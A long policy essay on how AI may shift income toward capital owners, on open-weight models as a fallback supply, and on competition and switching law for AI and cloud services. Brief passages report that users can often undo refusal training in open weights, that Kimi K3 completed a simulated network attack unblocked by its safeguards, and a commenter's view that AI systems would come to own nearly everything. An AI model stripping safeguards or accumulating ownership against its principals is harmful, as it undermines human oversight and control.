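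Past evidence is against the premise that capital can easily replace labour. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that the two were not highly substitutable, at least in the United States. Capital's share of income in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%, though it has recently reached 44% in American business outside farming. But those studies measured capital such as looms and lorries, which needed people to run it. Trammell and Patel think that sufficiently advanced AI and robots will not need people to run them, and that the old estimates will then no longer apply.

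AI could also hurt workers by taking over tasks, which raises a in this model. If a doubled to 0.7 while K and L stayed at 1, total income would remain 100 but wages would fall from 65 to 30. The fall in junior hiring in some exposed industries might be an early example of this, or it might be unrelated to AI.

### Why the gains may go to AI's customers

"Capital" in these formulas includes every delivery van, office block and data centre in the country, so the owners of AI models could receive very little of the gain from a rise in capital's share.

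How the savings from AI are split between its owners and users depends on competition between models. If an accountancy firm replaces $4m of wages with AI costing $0.5m, the other $3.5m goes to the firm's partners. If other firms do the same, firms will cut their fees to win business, and much of the money will end up with clients. The developer receives $0.5m and passes part of it to a cloud provider, which passes part of that to Nvidia. If the developer had no serious rivals, it could charge almost $4m and keep nearly all of the savings.

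Railways are an encouraging precedent. Trammell and Patel point out that most of the growth railways made possible went to people who bought and sold the goods they carried, not to the railways' owners. Much of the benefit in the Midwest went into higher farmland prices. They add that developers of a new technology still tend to gain more from it than the average firm.

The accountancy partners are AI users, and in this example they gain at their employees' expense. If AI replaces labour while models stay cheap, the important division will still be between people who own businesses and people who work for them, and the owners of models will be only one of the groups that gain.

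### Inherited capital

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth keeps concentrating unless wars or heavy taxes interrupt it, because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because accumulating capital made labour scarcer and raised wages, but that he will be right once AI removes the need for labour.

Trammell and Patel measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In America it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of it, income would become as unequal as wealth. But poorer people's wealth is largely in their homes, which contribute nothing to robot factories, and shares are much more concentrated. Trammell and Patel give 0.95 as an example of where income inequality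 might settle even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

Differences in saving and returns would then widen the gap. Suppose one family starts with $10m, earns 8% a year and saves three-quarters of that return, so its fortune grows by 6% a year. Another starts with $1m, earns 5% and saves two-fifths of the return, so its fortune grows by 2%. After fifty years the first family has about $184m and the second $2.7m, which raises the ratio between them from 10 to about 68. Today the second family's children could catch up a little by getting good jobs, but they couldn't in a fully automated economy, where a family that spent its fortune would never recover it.

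Poor countries would be in a similar position. They have been catching up with rich ones by importing machines and employing underused workers to run them. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop when machines can run without workers, leaving countries' incomes roughly in proportion to the capital they started with.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could raise capital's share but doubts that it would reach 100%. People accumulate capital only as long as it pays. If a $100,000 machine loses 10% of its value to wear each year and the investor could earn 5% elsewhere, the machine must bring in $15,000 a year in rent. AI chips lose about 30% of their value a year, according to an estimate that Trammell and Patel themselves cite, so $100,000 of chips would have to bring in $35,000. The faster AI improves, the faster existing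 equipment becomes obsolete, and the sooner people stop buying more. Capital's share might rise to 60% or 70% and stay there.

Albrecht's argument makes the extreme outcome less likely, but a capital share of 70% would still be about twice the historical norm. Workers would still have wages to bargain over, perhaps higher than today's. They would be much poorer than the owners but still useful to them, which is closer to Marx's class relation than anything in the fully automated economy. Trammell and Patel consider a progressive, international tax on capital essentially the only way to limit inequality. Albrecht objects that as long as labour still matters, such a tax would discourage investment and so reduce wages.

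Today's AI fortunes are new, which also complicates the forecast of an inherited class. Cursor was a small company less than two years before SpaceX bought it for $60bn. Trammell and Patel agree that founders change who ranks among the richest, since a new company's biggest gains go partly to people who weren't rich before. They expect this to end when AI systems start the companies and their owners simply inherit them. Nothing so far has tested that prediction. A commenter on the essay thought the heirs would lose too, because AI systems would understand new kinds of investment better than any human owner and would end up owning nearly everything themselves.

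### Governments that no longer need workers

Democracies can tax the rich, so the owners' position would be secure only if politics stopped restraining them. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that this might happen without anybody plotting it. In their view, governments since the industrial revolution have had selfish reasons to look after their people, because educated, healthy workers produce more and pay more tax. If AI did the work instead, those reasons would disappear.

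Suppose training a worker costs the government $1,000 and raises her pay by $6,000 over her career. At a tax rate of 20%, the government gets back $1,200, a profit of $200. If AI can do most of what she learned, the training might raise her pay by only $1,000. The government would then get back $200 and lose $800. It may still pay for the training out of kindness or because voters insist, but it would no longer have a financial reason to.

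Drago and Laine compare this with countries that depend on oil revenue. A government that gets its revenue from oil needs neither its people's taxes nor most of their labour. The political scientist Michael Ross supported this idea in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), which found that, among 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. He suggested that their rulers used the money to keep taxes low and pay for repression.

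Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). A country may depend on oil because bad government has prevented other industries from growing, in which case oil isn't to blame for the bad government. They therefore followed each country over time, in some cases back to 1800, to see whether it became less democratic as its oil income rose, and found that in general it did not. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the same data did show an effect after the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit, and the effect appeared once governments nationalised their oil.

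If Ross and Andersen are right, the main question is whether the money reaches the government without passing through its citizens' hands. Most of the revenue from AI now goes to private companies, as oil revenue did before the 1970s. A government that taxed those companies heavily and paid everyone an allowance would protect people from poverty, but it would also become more like an oil state. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so the money needn't corrupt a country with strong institutions. But Norwegians still had leverage because they could strike and serve in the army, and the curse that Drago and Laine describe would weaken both sources of it.

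Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They argue that taxing the rich should become easier once it no longer risks discouraging hard work. They also suggest that ordinary people might keep some power because AI would let many of them do great damage, for instance with engineered viruses. The reader who expected AI systems to own everything objected that viruses endanger people far more than they endanger a state that runs on machines, and that a government facing such threats would want to control its population more tightly. This objection seems right, and few voters would want their rights to depend on the threat of a plague.

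Governments could still overrule AI companies in 2026, as the Commerce Department did with its letter about Fable 5. But Amazon's chief executive had reportedly complained to the White House first, so the case also illustrates that some owners have influence with officials.

### What 272 experts thought

Saeri and colleagues asked specialists in AI risk how worried they were about concentrated power. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questions in several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 finished all three rounds. The experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they knew about.

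Eighty of them claimed expertise in "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". On average, the experts gave this risk an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations and governments carried on as they were, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 25%. With practical, affordable countermeasures, the chance fell to 11%. It ranked fourth of the 24 risks by average severity. When all the experts chose up to three risks that concerned them most, nearly a quarter included this one, and only weapons and cyberattacks got more votes. They agreed that AI users were extremely vulnerable to it.

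These are the opinions of people who study AI's dangers for a living, who may be more worried than others. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to rate extreme events as more likely than practised forecasters do. There are no past cases from which to calculate the chance, and the experts disagreed most about the worst outcomes. Nearly four-fifths of the experts were from Europe or North America.

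Another difficulty is the definition of catastrophe, which could mean more than a million deaths, over $100bn in losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy. One expert pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would lose $100bn if they were out of work for a year, even if society as a whole was flourishing. Another, explaining a high rating for concentrated power, described investors losing money when large AI companies squeezed out well-funded start-ups. That would be a serious harm on the study's scale, but it would mostly hurt rich people. The 18% is therefore good evidence that specialists take concentrated power seriously, but not that they expect a new class system.

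### Lords and tenants

Some writers think a new class system already exists. In *Welcome to Technofeudalism*, Varoufakis (2024) argues that the owners of digital platforms now extract rent as feudal lords did. He calls ordinary users "cloud serfs" because their unpaid posts and clicks make the platforms more valuable. He calls businesses that can reach customers only through a platform "vassal capitalists". Pollard's *Review of Technofeudalism* (2023) explains that in this theory traditional capitalists still flourish but no longer drive the economy.

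In the Wired interview *Welcome to the Age of Technofeudalism* (2024), Varoufakis contrasted a shopping mall, which charges shops a fixed rent, with Apple's app store, which takes 30% of sales. If a shop with a rent of $30,000 doubles its sales from $100,000 to $200,000, it still pays the mall $30,000, but on Apple's terms it would pay $60,000. The contrast is less clear than he suggests, since many malls also take a percentage of sales and are not usually called feudal.

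A start-up that builds its product on a rented AI model resembles one of Varoufakis's vassals, because the amount it pays its supplier grows with its sales, as Cursor's did. But the supplier needs computing power to produce each extra answer, so part of the bill covers a real cost, and a rival supplier can offer the same service for less.

Morozov had already criticised the comparison with feudalism in 2022. A medieval peasant had his own tools and animals and could feed himself. The lord took part of the harvest by law or by force and had little reason to make the farm more productive. Capitalists instead rely on people's need for wages and have to keep improving their products to survive. By this test, AI developers are capitalists, because they spend enormous sums competing with one another and cannot use force to stop customers from cancelling their subscriptions.

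Morozov also reviews an old dispute among Marxists about whether capitalism ever relied only on wages and competition. Some held that it had always depended on seizing resources by force, especially from poorer countries. If they are right, finding tribute and coercion in the digital economy doesn't prove that capitalism has ended. The French economist Cédric Durand continued to defend the feudal comparison against Morozov and others in *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?* (2025). One of his critics, Frédéric Lordon, feared that attacking "technofeudalism" would distract people from opposing capitalism.

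Morozov also describes a different idea of feudalism, held by historians outside the Marxist tradition. They see it as a system of private power, in which people lived under rules they had no part in making and could not appeal against a verdict. They contrast it with citizenship, which gives people rights under a common law. This version fits AI users better. When Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's supply of Claude at a few days' notice, nobody had to use force, and Windsurf's managers were capitalists themselves, but they had no say in the decision. A right to longer notice would have helped them even without any change in Anthropic's ownership.

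## Open-weight models as an alternative supply

A firm that has downloaded an open-weight model doesn't need a right to longer notice before withdrawal, because the developer can't take the model back. The copy on the firm's computers will work the same way even if the developer goes bankrupt or gets into a dispute with its government. The firm is protected only as long as it can run the model and the model is good enough for its work.

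### What a download gives its user

Britain's AI Security Institute tests open-weight models for dangerous abilities, but it also acknowledges their benefits. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that users can run the models privately, adapt them, and build on a version that no supplier can change or retire. Nobody can raise the price of the model itself, and a finance ministry that runs one on its own computers can use it to work on a draft budget without sending the draft to a foreign company.

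Many users rent an open-weight model from a host instead of running it themselves. The host can still see their data, raise its price or end the contract. But moving the same model to another host should cost much less than the $0.6m in the first example, because most of that money went on fitting a product to a different model.

Both kinds of user still need chips, electricity and skilled staff. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* points out that the same few companies dominate chips and cloud computing whether the model is open or closed. Users also depend on the developer for the next version, because they get the finished weights but usually not the training data or complete code needed to build it themselves.

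### Running Kimi K3 in-house

The weights of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, take up the memory of at least 20 H200 chips. The chips usually come eight to a server, so a firm would need 24. If it rented them around the clock at $3 an hour each and employed two engineers at $16,000 a month each (both prices are invented), it would pay about $53,000 a month for the chips and $32,000 for the engineers. The total of $85,000 would be the same however much the firm used the model.

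AISI calculated what a test run of 100m tokens cost through an API in mid-2026, at the developers' advertised prices. Dividing $85,000 by each price gives the volume at which the firm's own system would break even:

| Model used through an API | Cost of 100m tokens | Break-even runs per month | Tokens per second at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | 1,000 | 38,000 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | $46 | 1,850 | 70,000 |
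| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | $1.19 | 71,000 | 2.7 million |

A company with 500 programmers would reach the first break-even point if each of them used 200m tokens a month. At OpenAI's price for the newer GPT-6.1 Terra, it would have to run the 100-step task that cost Ana $10 about 8,500 times a month to break even. The company would break even at these volumes only if the 24 chips could handle them, which depends on the model, the software and how much of the text repeats. The chips are very unlikely to manage 2.7 million tokens a second, so on cost alone the company could not compete with DeepSeek's own service.

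A host serves many customers, who keep its chips busy at night and at weekends. A firm that only wants to save money is therefore usually better off renting an open-weight model from a host. Running the model in-house makes more sense for a firm with very heavy, steady use, or one that will pay extra for secrecy and control.

Smaller models are much cheaper to run. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B would fit on one H200, which rents for about $2,200 a month. But it is much weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in November. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Qwen scores 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests, and Kimi scores 47. Qwen may be good enough for sorting documents.

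A firm that wants only a backup can spend even less. It can keep a copy of Kimi K3's weights on an ordinary external hard drive, test its product on a hosted version now and then, and rent chips if its main supplier cuts it off. This could shorten the three months without a model to a few days. But if the same cutoff hits thousands of firms, they will all want chips that week. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep both the weights and the capacity to run them.

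### How far open-weight models trail

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. To measure the gap on each day, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better.

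The estimated lag depends on when an open-weight model counts as having caught up. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April, scored 151.6, ahead of GPT-5 at 150.0 but behind Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out five months earlier. Because such scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It treated an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch had required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag would have been six months.

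Estimates from later in the year give a longer gap, but they mostly measure other things. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December, puts China six to seven months behind the United States. This figure compares countries, so it includes closed Chinese models. It relies on Epoch AI's average since 2023, a period in which the gap ranged from four to 14 months. ChinaTalk would add about two months because American developers often keep their best models private for a while before release.

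Tom's Hardware wrote in November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind if they lost access to chips and to American models' answers. It also cited an October Epoch AI finding of a six-to-seven-month lag as if it described AI in general, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* shows that the figure covers only cyber capabilities.

*How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag closed ones by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public test questions, which would raise its scores on those tests. But people who run private tests often use outside hosts, and according to the same analysis, poor hosting can make an open-weight model look worse than it is.

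The estimates therefore don't show that the lag grew from four months to nine between May and December. By Epoch's stricter rule, the lag was already six months in the spring. It may have widened in the autumn, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, 18 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro. However, a change in the index that disadvantaged Chinese models accounts for some of that gap.

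The British and American governments tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities before Moonshot released the weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well below the leading American models but better than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in this field. K3 completed a simulated attack on a small, poorly defended network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts. The results are preliminary, and the testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities.

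A half-year lag matters most to users with the hardest problems. According to Interconnects, closed models keep making new tasks possible, and open-weight models make those tasks far cheaper once they can do them.

### What customers did after June

The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June made some customers consider alternatives for the first time. Dawn quoted Haitham Mengad, co-founder of a music start-up, who said losing the model had made him realise it was "almost like a drug". He now saw open-weight models as an alternative and wasn't worried that the best ones were Chinese. Oren Michels, who runs another AI company, said large firms no longer bought from only one developer.

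On the OpenRouter marketplace, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% in January to 33% in June, and DeepSeek took a clear lead. The order that took Fable 5 offline came only on 12 June, so it can't explain most of the fall. Dawn notes that closed models had been getting more expensive to use. GLM-5.2, which was free to download and nearly as good on several tests, also came out in June.

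The three companies may have sold more on OpenRouter even as their share fell. If total tokens there doubled, a 33% share in June would be a fifth more tokens than a 55% share in January. OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Across the whole market, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. Low prices and free downloads explain part of that difference, but it hardly suggests that most customers have left.

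### How the supply could shrink

Publishing a model's weights makes it hard to earn money from the model, because competitors can sell access to it too. A developer may do it to attract users and then stop once it has them. Alibaba, long a major source of open-weight models, kept its larger Qwen 4 closed. As of November, Google had released no new model in its open-weight Gemma series since April. Dawn reported in the summer that Meta had also stepped back from open models, though Meta signed a public statement supporting them in July. Small Western developers are filling part of the gap. Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines, scores as high as Alibaba's much older Qwen 3.8-27B.

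Developers can also publish a model's weights but restrict their use. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3 under its own licence. A licence can require large hosts to pay the developer a share of their sales. If a host needs $1.00 per million tokens to cover its costs and the share is 20%, it must charge $1.25. Some hosts might drop the model, leaving users with fewer hosts to switch to in a dispute. But the fee could also fund the next version, and a developer with no income from its open-weight models has more reason to stop making them.

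Chinese developers, who make most of the best open-weight models, also face pressure from their American competitors. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power, which should put them about 13 months ahead. The institute thinks distillation closes half that gap. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's improvements came from distillation.

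OpenAI and Anthropic have made distillation harder by hiding their models' full reasoning and using classifiers to spot suspicious requests. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers now collect 90–99% less data. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. No outsider has confirmed either figure, and both companies gain if their competitors fall behind. Anthropic expects people to find ways round its defences. A distiller can still see much of what a model does when it writes software, such as the files it edits, and can check the resulting code by running it.

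A chip shortage would take longer to show its effect but could do more damage. Zhipu had expected to release GLM-5.5 in November, but one source in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* said the American rule of November 2026 on renting computing power abroad could delay it until early 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said its major releases might come more than a year apart, instead of about six months, if it lost all its overseas computing power. Huawei chips could replace some of what these companies lose, and one analyst quoted by Lin called 2027 the critical year for finding out.

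Washington could also restrict the use of existing Chinese models. Reports in July that it was considering this alarmed American start-ups, many of which build on these models. The Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, asked the government to distinguish between services run from China, whose operators can read what users send, and Chinese models running on American computers, whose developers cannot. The distinction is sensible, although a developer could still plant hidden flaws in a model.

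For Woodward and Rogoyski, such restrictions would undermine the main reason for having a fallback. If the United States can shut a country out of American closed models and also decide which open-weight models its allies may use, access to both kinds of model depends on the same government. A ban could not erase copies people had already downloaded, but it could make using them illegal. Hosts and software companies that sell to Americans would probably comply.

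### The dispute over open weights

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published a statement called *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM and Mistral were among the signatories, and by 3 August more than 270 had signed, according to Truthout. They asked the government to widen access to computing power, pay for datasets and testing tools, and avoid restrictions that might slow development.

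Their security argument was that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. If everyone relies on a few closed models, they said, a failure in one affects everybody, and outsiders can't inspect the models to find the fault beforehand. They had a recent example in Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-weight models. When OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a test in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

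OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign the statement when it first appeared, and that same week they were warning officials in Washington about Chinese open-weight models. The case against open release is strongest for models that can help attackers. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban a customer or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer who publishes the weights gives up these options for good, and that users can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, says attackers also adapt faster than defenders, and gives the example of a ransomware gang that can change its methods in a week when a hospital can't.

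Epoch AI's research in October gives this warning some support. GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 per attack, before users had received the fixes. Defenders can use the same model to find flaws first, but that doesn't help people still waiting for an update.

Both sides have commercial interests, though these don't settle whether their arguments are right. Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of firms run their own models, and OpenAI and Anthropic sell more access to their models if those firms can't. Truthout, which distrusts both sides, adds that Amazon, Microsoft and Google also signed the statement and will rent out the computers either way.

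The two sides disagree so sharply because both are arguing about the power to recall a model. A developer that could recall a dangerous model from everyone could also take a harmless one away from a customer it disliked, and a government could order it to do either. An open-weight model protects its users from this only because nobody can recall it.

The decision therefore has to come before release. Defenders currently have a few months with the best closed models before open-weight ones catch up, and AISI treats this as time to prepare. This time would be more useful if somebody also tested each strong open-weight model before its release and asked the developer to wait if defenders weren't ready. British and American testers examined Kimi K3 four days before the date Moonshot had announced for releasing its weights, which left little time to act on the results. The White House's voluntary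 reviews reportedly don't cover open models. For most models the wait could be short or unnecessary, since a model that sorts documents and translates letters gives its users independence without helping attackers much.

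## Competition law, switching rights and duties to serve

Customers can't download a closed model, so they depend on terms that its owner sets. The law can restrict those terms. Switching rights make it cheaper for a customer to leave, competition law is meant to ensure there are other suppliers to go to, and a duty to serve limits when a supplier can turn customers away. The EU already has switching rights for cloud services and is close to applying its strictest competition rules to the two largest providers. A duty to serve in AI is still mainly an academic proposal.

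### Leaving a cloud provider in Europe

Since 12 September 2025, the EU Data Act has given customers of cloud services a right to switch providers. A provider can't demand more than two months' notice, and DLA Piper (2025) notes that this overrides any minimum term, even in contracts signed before the Act applied. The provider then normally has 30 days to help the customer move. If 30 days is technically unfeasible, the provider can take up to seven months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *EU Data Act*. Including notice, a switch therefore takes at most about three months in ordinary cases and nine months in difficult ones. The customer then has at least another 30 days to retrieve data.

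The provider must let customers export their data, which Taylor Wessing describes as essentially whatever the customer uploaded. The provider can withhold data about how its service works internally if releasing it might expose trade secrets, as long as this doesn't delay the customer's switch.

Cloud companies have usually charged customers for taking data out, and these "egress fees" can make leaving expensive. Until 12 January 2027, a provider may charge a departing customer only what the move costs the provider, and after that it may charge nothing. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed exempting some older contracts from most of the switching rules, but the ban on these charges would still apply to them. cloudmagazin (2026) still gave the January date in July, and TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* (2026) still gave it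 after the end of November.

### What an AI customer could take along

The Act covers services that give on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources. A developer that runs one model for thousands of customers on the same chips arguably provides such a service. But *The digital decade and its transformative impact on cloud* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) described it as unclear whether the Act would cover "AI as a Service".

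Even if it does, a firm leaving a model API would take little that it didn't already have. It could export its prompts, its stored conversations and the examples it used to fine-tune the model (train it further for the firm's own work). It probably couldn't take the fine-tuned model, because that consists mostly of the supplier's own weights. Its test results wouldn't carry over either, because a prompt that works 98% of the time on one model may work only 90% of the time on another. Faegre Drinker (2025) explains that the old provider must offer information, technical support and, where appropriate, tools, but doesn't have to rebuild the service at the new one.

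The firm in the first example had to spend $600,000 on rewriting and testing to change models. Suppose its supplier also holds 400 terabytes of its data and charges $75 a terabyte, or $30,000 in total, to export them. Moving would then cost $630,000, so the supplier could charge $210,000 a year more than an equally good rival over three years. Without the export fee, it could still charge $200,000 a year more.

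The right to end a long contract could be worth much more than the saving on the export fee. If the firm has signed up for three years at $1.0m a year and leaves after one, it no longer owes the remaining $2.0m. But Deloitte Legal points out that the Act allows "proportionate early termination penalties", provided the supplier disclosed them before the firm signed. A penalty of $0.5m would cost the firm almost seventeen times what it saved on the export fee. The value of the right therefore depends largely on what penalties courts accept as proportionate.

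All these rights are for customers that have decided to leave, and they do little for a customer whose supplier has cut it off. Another part of the Act presumes some contract terms unfair if they let a supplier end the contract at unreasonably short notice without serious grounds. However, that part concerns terms about data access and use, and may not cover a contract for a model's answers.

### British and European action on the cloud

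Fewer than 1% of British cloud customers change provider each year, according to *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator. Vercel's customers, by contrast, often shift part of their work between AI models, though this is much easier than leaving a supplier altogether. A firm may therefore be able to change models freely within a cloud that it can't practically leave.

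Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Microsoft and Amazon Web Services each had 30–40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure across Britain and the European Economic Area in 2024, while Google had 5–10%. Both leaders had earned well above their cost of capital for years. British customers spent £10.5bn on cloud services that year. As an illustration, the CMA calculated that they would be overpaying by about £500m if prices were 5% too high, but it didn't claim to have measured an overcharge.

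The CMA's inquiry group recommended investigating both companies for "strategic market status", which would let the regulator impose binding rules on them. In March 2026 the CMA's board decided against this for the time being. It relied instead on changes the companies had volunteered, such as lower egress fees. Mondaq's *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions Around Use* (2026) reports that the changes also included applying EU Data Act standards to British customers. Kip Meek, who had chaired the inquiry, called the decision sensible and pragmatic. Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller cloud company, replied that voluntary commitments from tech giants are hard to enforce. The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword* quotes both men.

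According to its page *Business software and cloud services* (2026), the CMA thought by October that Amazon and Microsoft could do more, and it was still collecting evidence in November. It has not ruled out a full investigation. It has also proposed giving Microsoft's business software strategic market status, with a final decision due by 13 February 2027. Macfarlanes' *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026) explains that this would let the CMA act on the terms Microsoft sets for using its software in rival clouds.

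In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, its rulebook for the largest platforms. In June 2026 it reached the preliminary view that they should, even though neither met the Act's numerical thresholds. It cited high switching costs, years of market leadership, and AI tools and partnerships that had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement" (European Commission, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). Eleven months earlier, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority had found that AI played a limited part in customers' choice of cloud, although it expected that to change.

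A final decision was still pending at the end of November, but two unnamed sources expected it within weeks, according to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*. Amazon and Microsoft would then have six months to comply. According to The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny under EU’s tech* (2026), they would probably have to make their services work with those of other companies, and face limits on locking customers in and favouring their own products. In a third investigation, the Commission is examining whether the existing obligations suit cloud services.

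Amazon says European customers have plenty of choice. Microsoft complains that regulators are ignoring Google's growing cloud business. That complaint is reasonable, because Google has its own frontier models and would benefit from rules that applied only to its two larger cloud competitors.

### American scrutiny of AI partnerships

In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on cloud companies' investments in AI developers. It covered three partnerships: Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The cloud companies had obtained various combinations of equity, shares of revenue, exclusivity and rights to be consulted. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' clouds. In a hypothetical case, a cloud company invests $4bn on condition that the developer spends $3bn of it on the company's computing services.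 The cloud company gets most of its cash back as sales, and the developer builds its systems around that cloud.

The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch clouds, leave other companies short of computing power and skilled staff, and give the investors confidential information about developers they compete with. The report didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. The investments also helped fund two developers whose models compete with Google's, and without that money there might now be fewer frontier developers.

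None of these American, British or European efforts would by itself create another frontier developer, because training would still cost too much for most entrants. But they could stop a cloud company from using its position to push customers towards its own model.

### Treating AI suppliers like railways

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the American law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) propose going beyond competition law and regulating the concentrated layers of the AI supply chain with tools that governments have long used on railways and utilities. One tool, a non-discrimination rule, would require the owner of a cloud or a model to serve similar customers on similar terms. Another, structural separation, would stop a company that controls one layer from competing in another that depends on it. An earlier policy brief, *Antimonopoly Tools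 for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Sitaraman and Narechania, 2023), argued that besides affecting prices, monopoly in AI could discourage investment and innovation, harm users and threaten national security.

Suppose a developer charges every outside coding tool $60 a month for a typical programmer's use of its model, and sells its own tool, with the same use included, for $50. It treats all outsiders alike, but none of them can match its price. A regulator could tell it to charge its own tool $60 as well, but that would only move money from one of its accounts to another. The CMA found that Microsoft did something similar when it sometimes charged Amazon and Google more for its software than it charged its own cloud customers. Separating the model business from the tool business would remove the motive to favour its own tool. Congress tried this kind of remedy in 1906, when it stopped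 railways from carrying coal from their own mines.

Separation would also be very disruptive. A strict version would break up Google and might force OpenAI to choose between selling its model to other companies and running ChatGPT. A ban on cloud companies owning stakes in developers would have prevented the investments that the Federal Trade Commission studied. It therefore makes sense to try non-discrimination rules first and keep separation for companies that repeatedly evade them.

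Even a non-discrimination rule could discourage investment if it came with a low regulated price. Suppose training a model costs $1bn and has an even chance of success. A successful model must then earn at least $2bn after running costs to justify the investment. A regulator who looked only at the successful model might think $1.5bn a generous return on $1bn and set a price that limited earnings to that amount. The developer's expected earnings would fall to $0.75bn, less than the cost of training, and it wouldn't train the next model. Regulators could avoid this by leaving the general price alone and requiring only that the developer charge competitors no more than other customers. That should be enough as long as developers compete as hard as they did in 2026.

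### When a competitor asks for access

American antitrust law rarely requires a company to supply its competitors. In 1985 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the owner of three of the four ski mountains in Aspen. The company had ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth and refused to sell that competitor lift tickets even at full price. But in the *Trinko* decision of 2004, the Court treated the Aspen case as close to the limit of the law, partly because forced sharing could weaken the incentive to invest.

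European law protects the supplier less. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Google's refusal to let an Italian app for charging electric cars work with Android Auto, its software for car screens. The Court held that a dominant company that has built a platform for others to use can break the law by refusing an app access, even if the app could survive without it. The company can still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security. A model API is also built for other companies' software, so a court might extend the reasoning to it. But the court would first have to find that the developer was dominant, which would be difficult because the lead in usage changes hands so often.

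A duty to serve would apply without proof of dominance, so it would need its own way to tell fair refusals from unfair ones. A good first test is whether the supplier would also refuse a customer that posed the same danger but didn't compete with it. A workable rule might let a supplier refuse a customer over a risk it had described in advance, provided it treated everyone who posed that risk the same way and no milder measure would address it. The supplier would have to give reasons and, unless waiting was dangerous, enough notice for the customer to move. An independent reviewer could check the decision quickly.

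| What the reviewer would check | A competitor refused over distillation | A bank refused a model that can find security flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Risk described in advance | Training a model on the supplier's outputs | Theft or misuse of the model |
| Comparable customers | Heavy users that sell no competing product | Other banks with similar security |
| Milder conditions | Audits, or limits on how it stores outputs | A guarded version, or supervised use |
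| Notice | Months, if it is already a customer | None for a new applicant |

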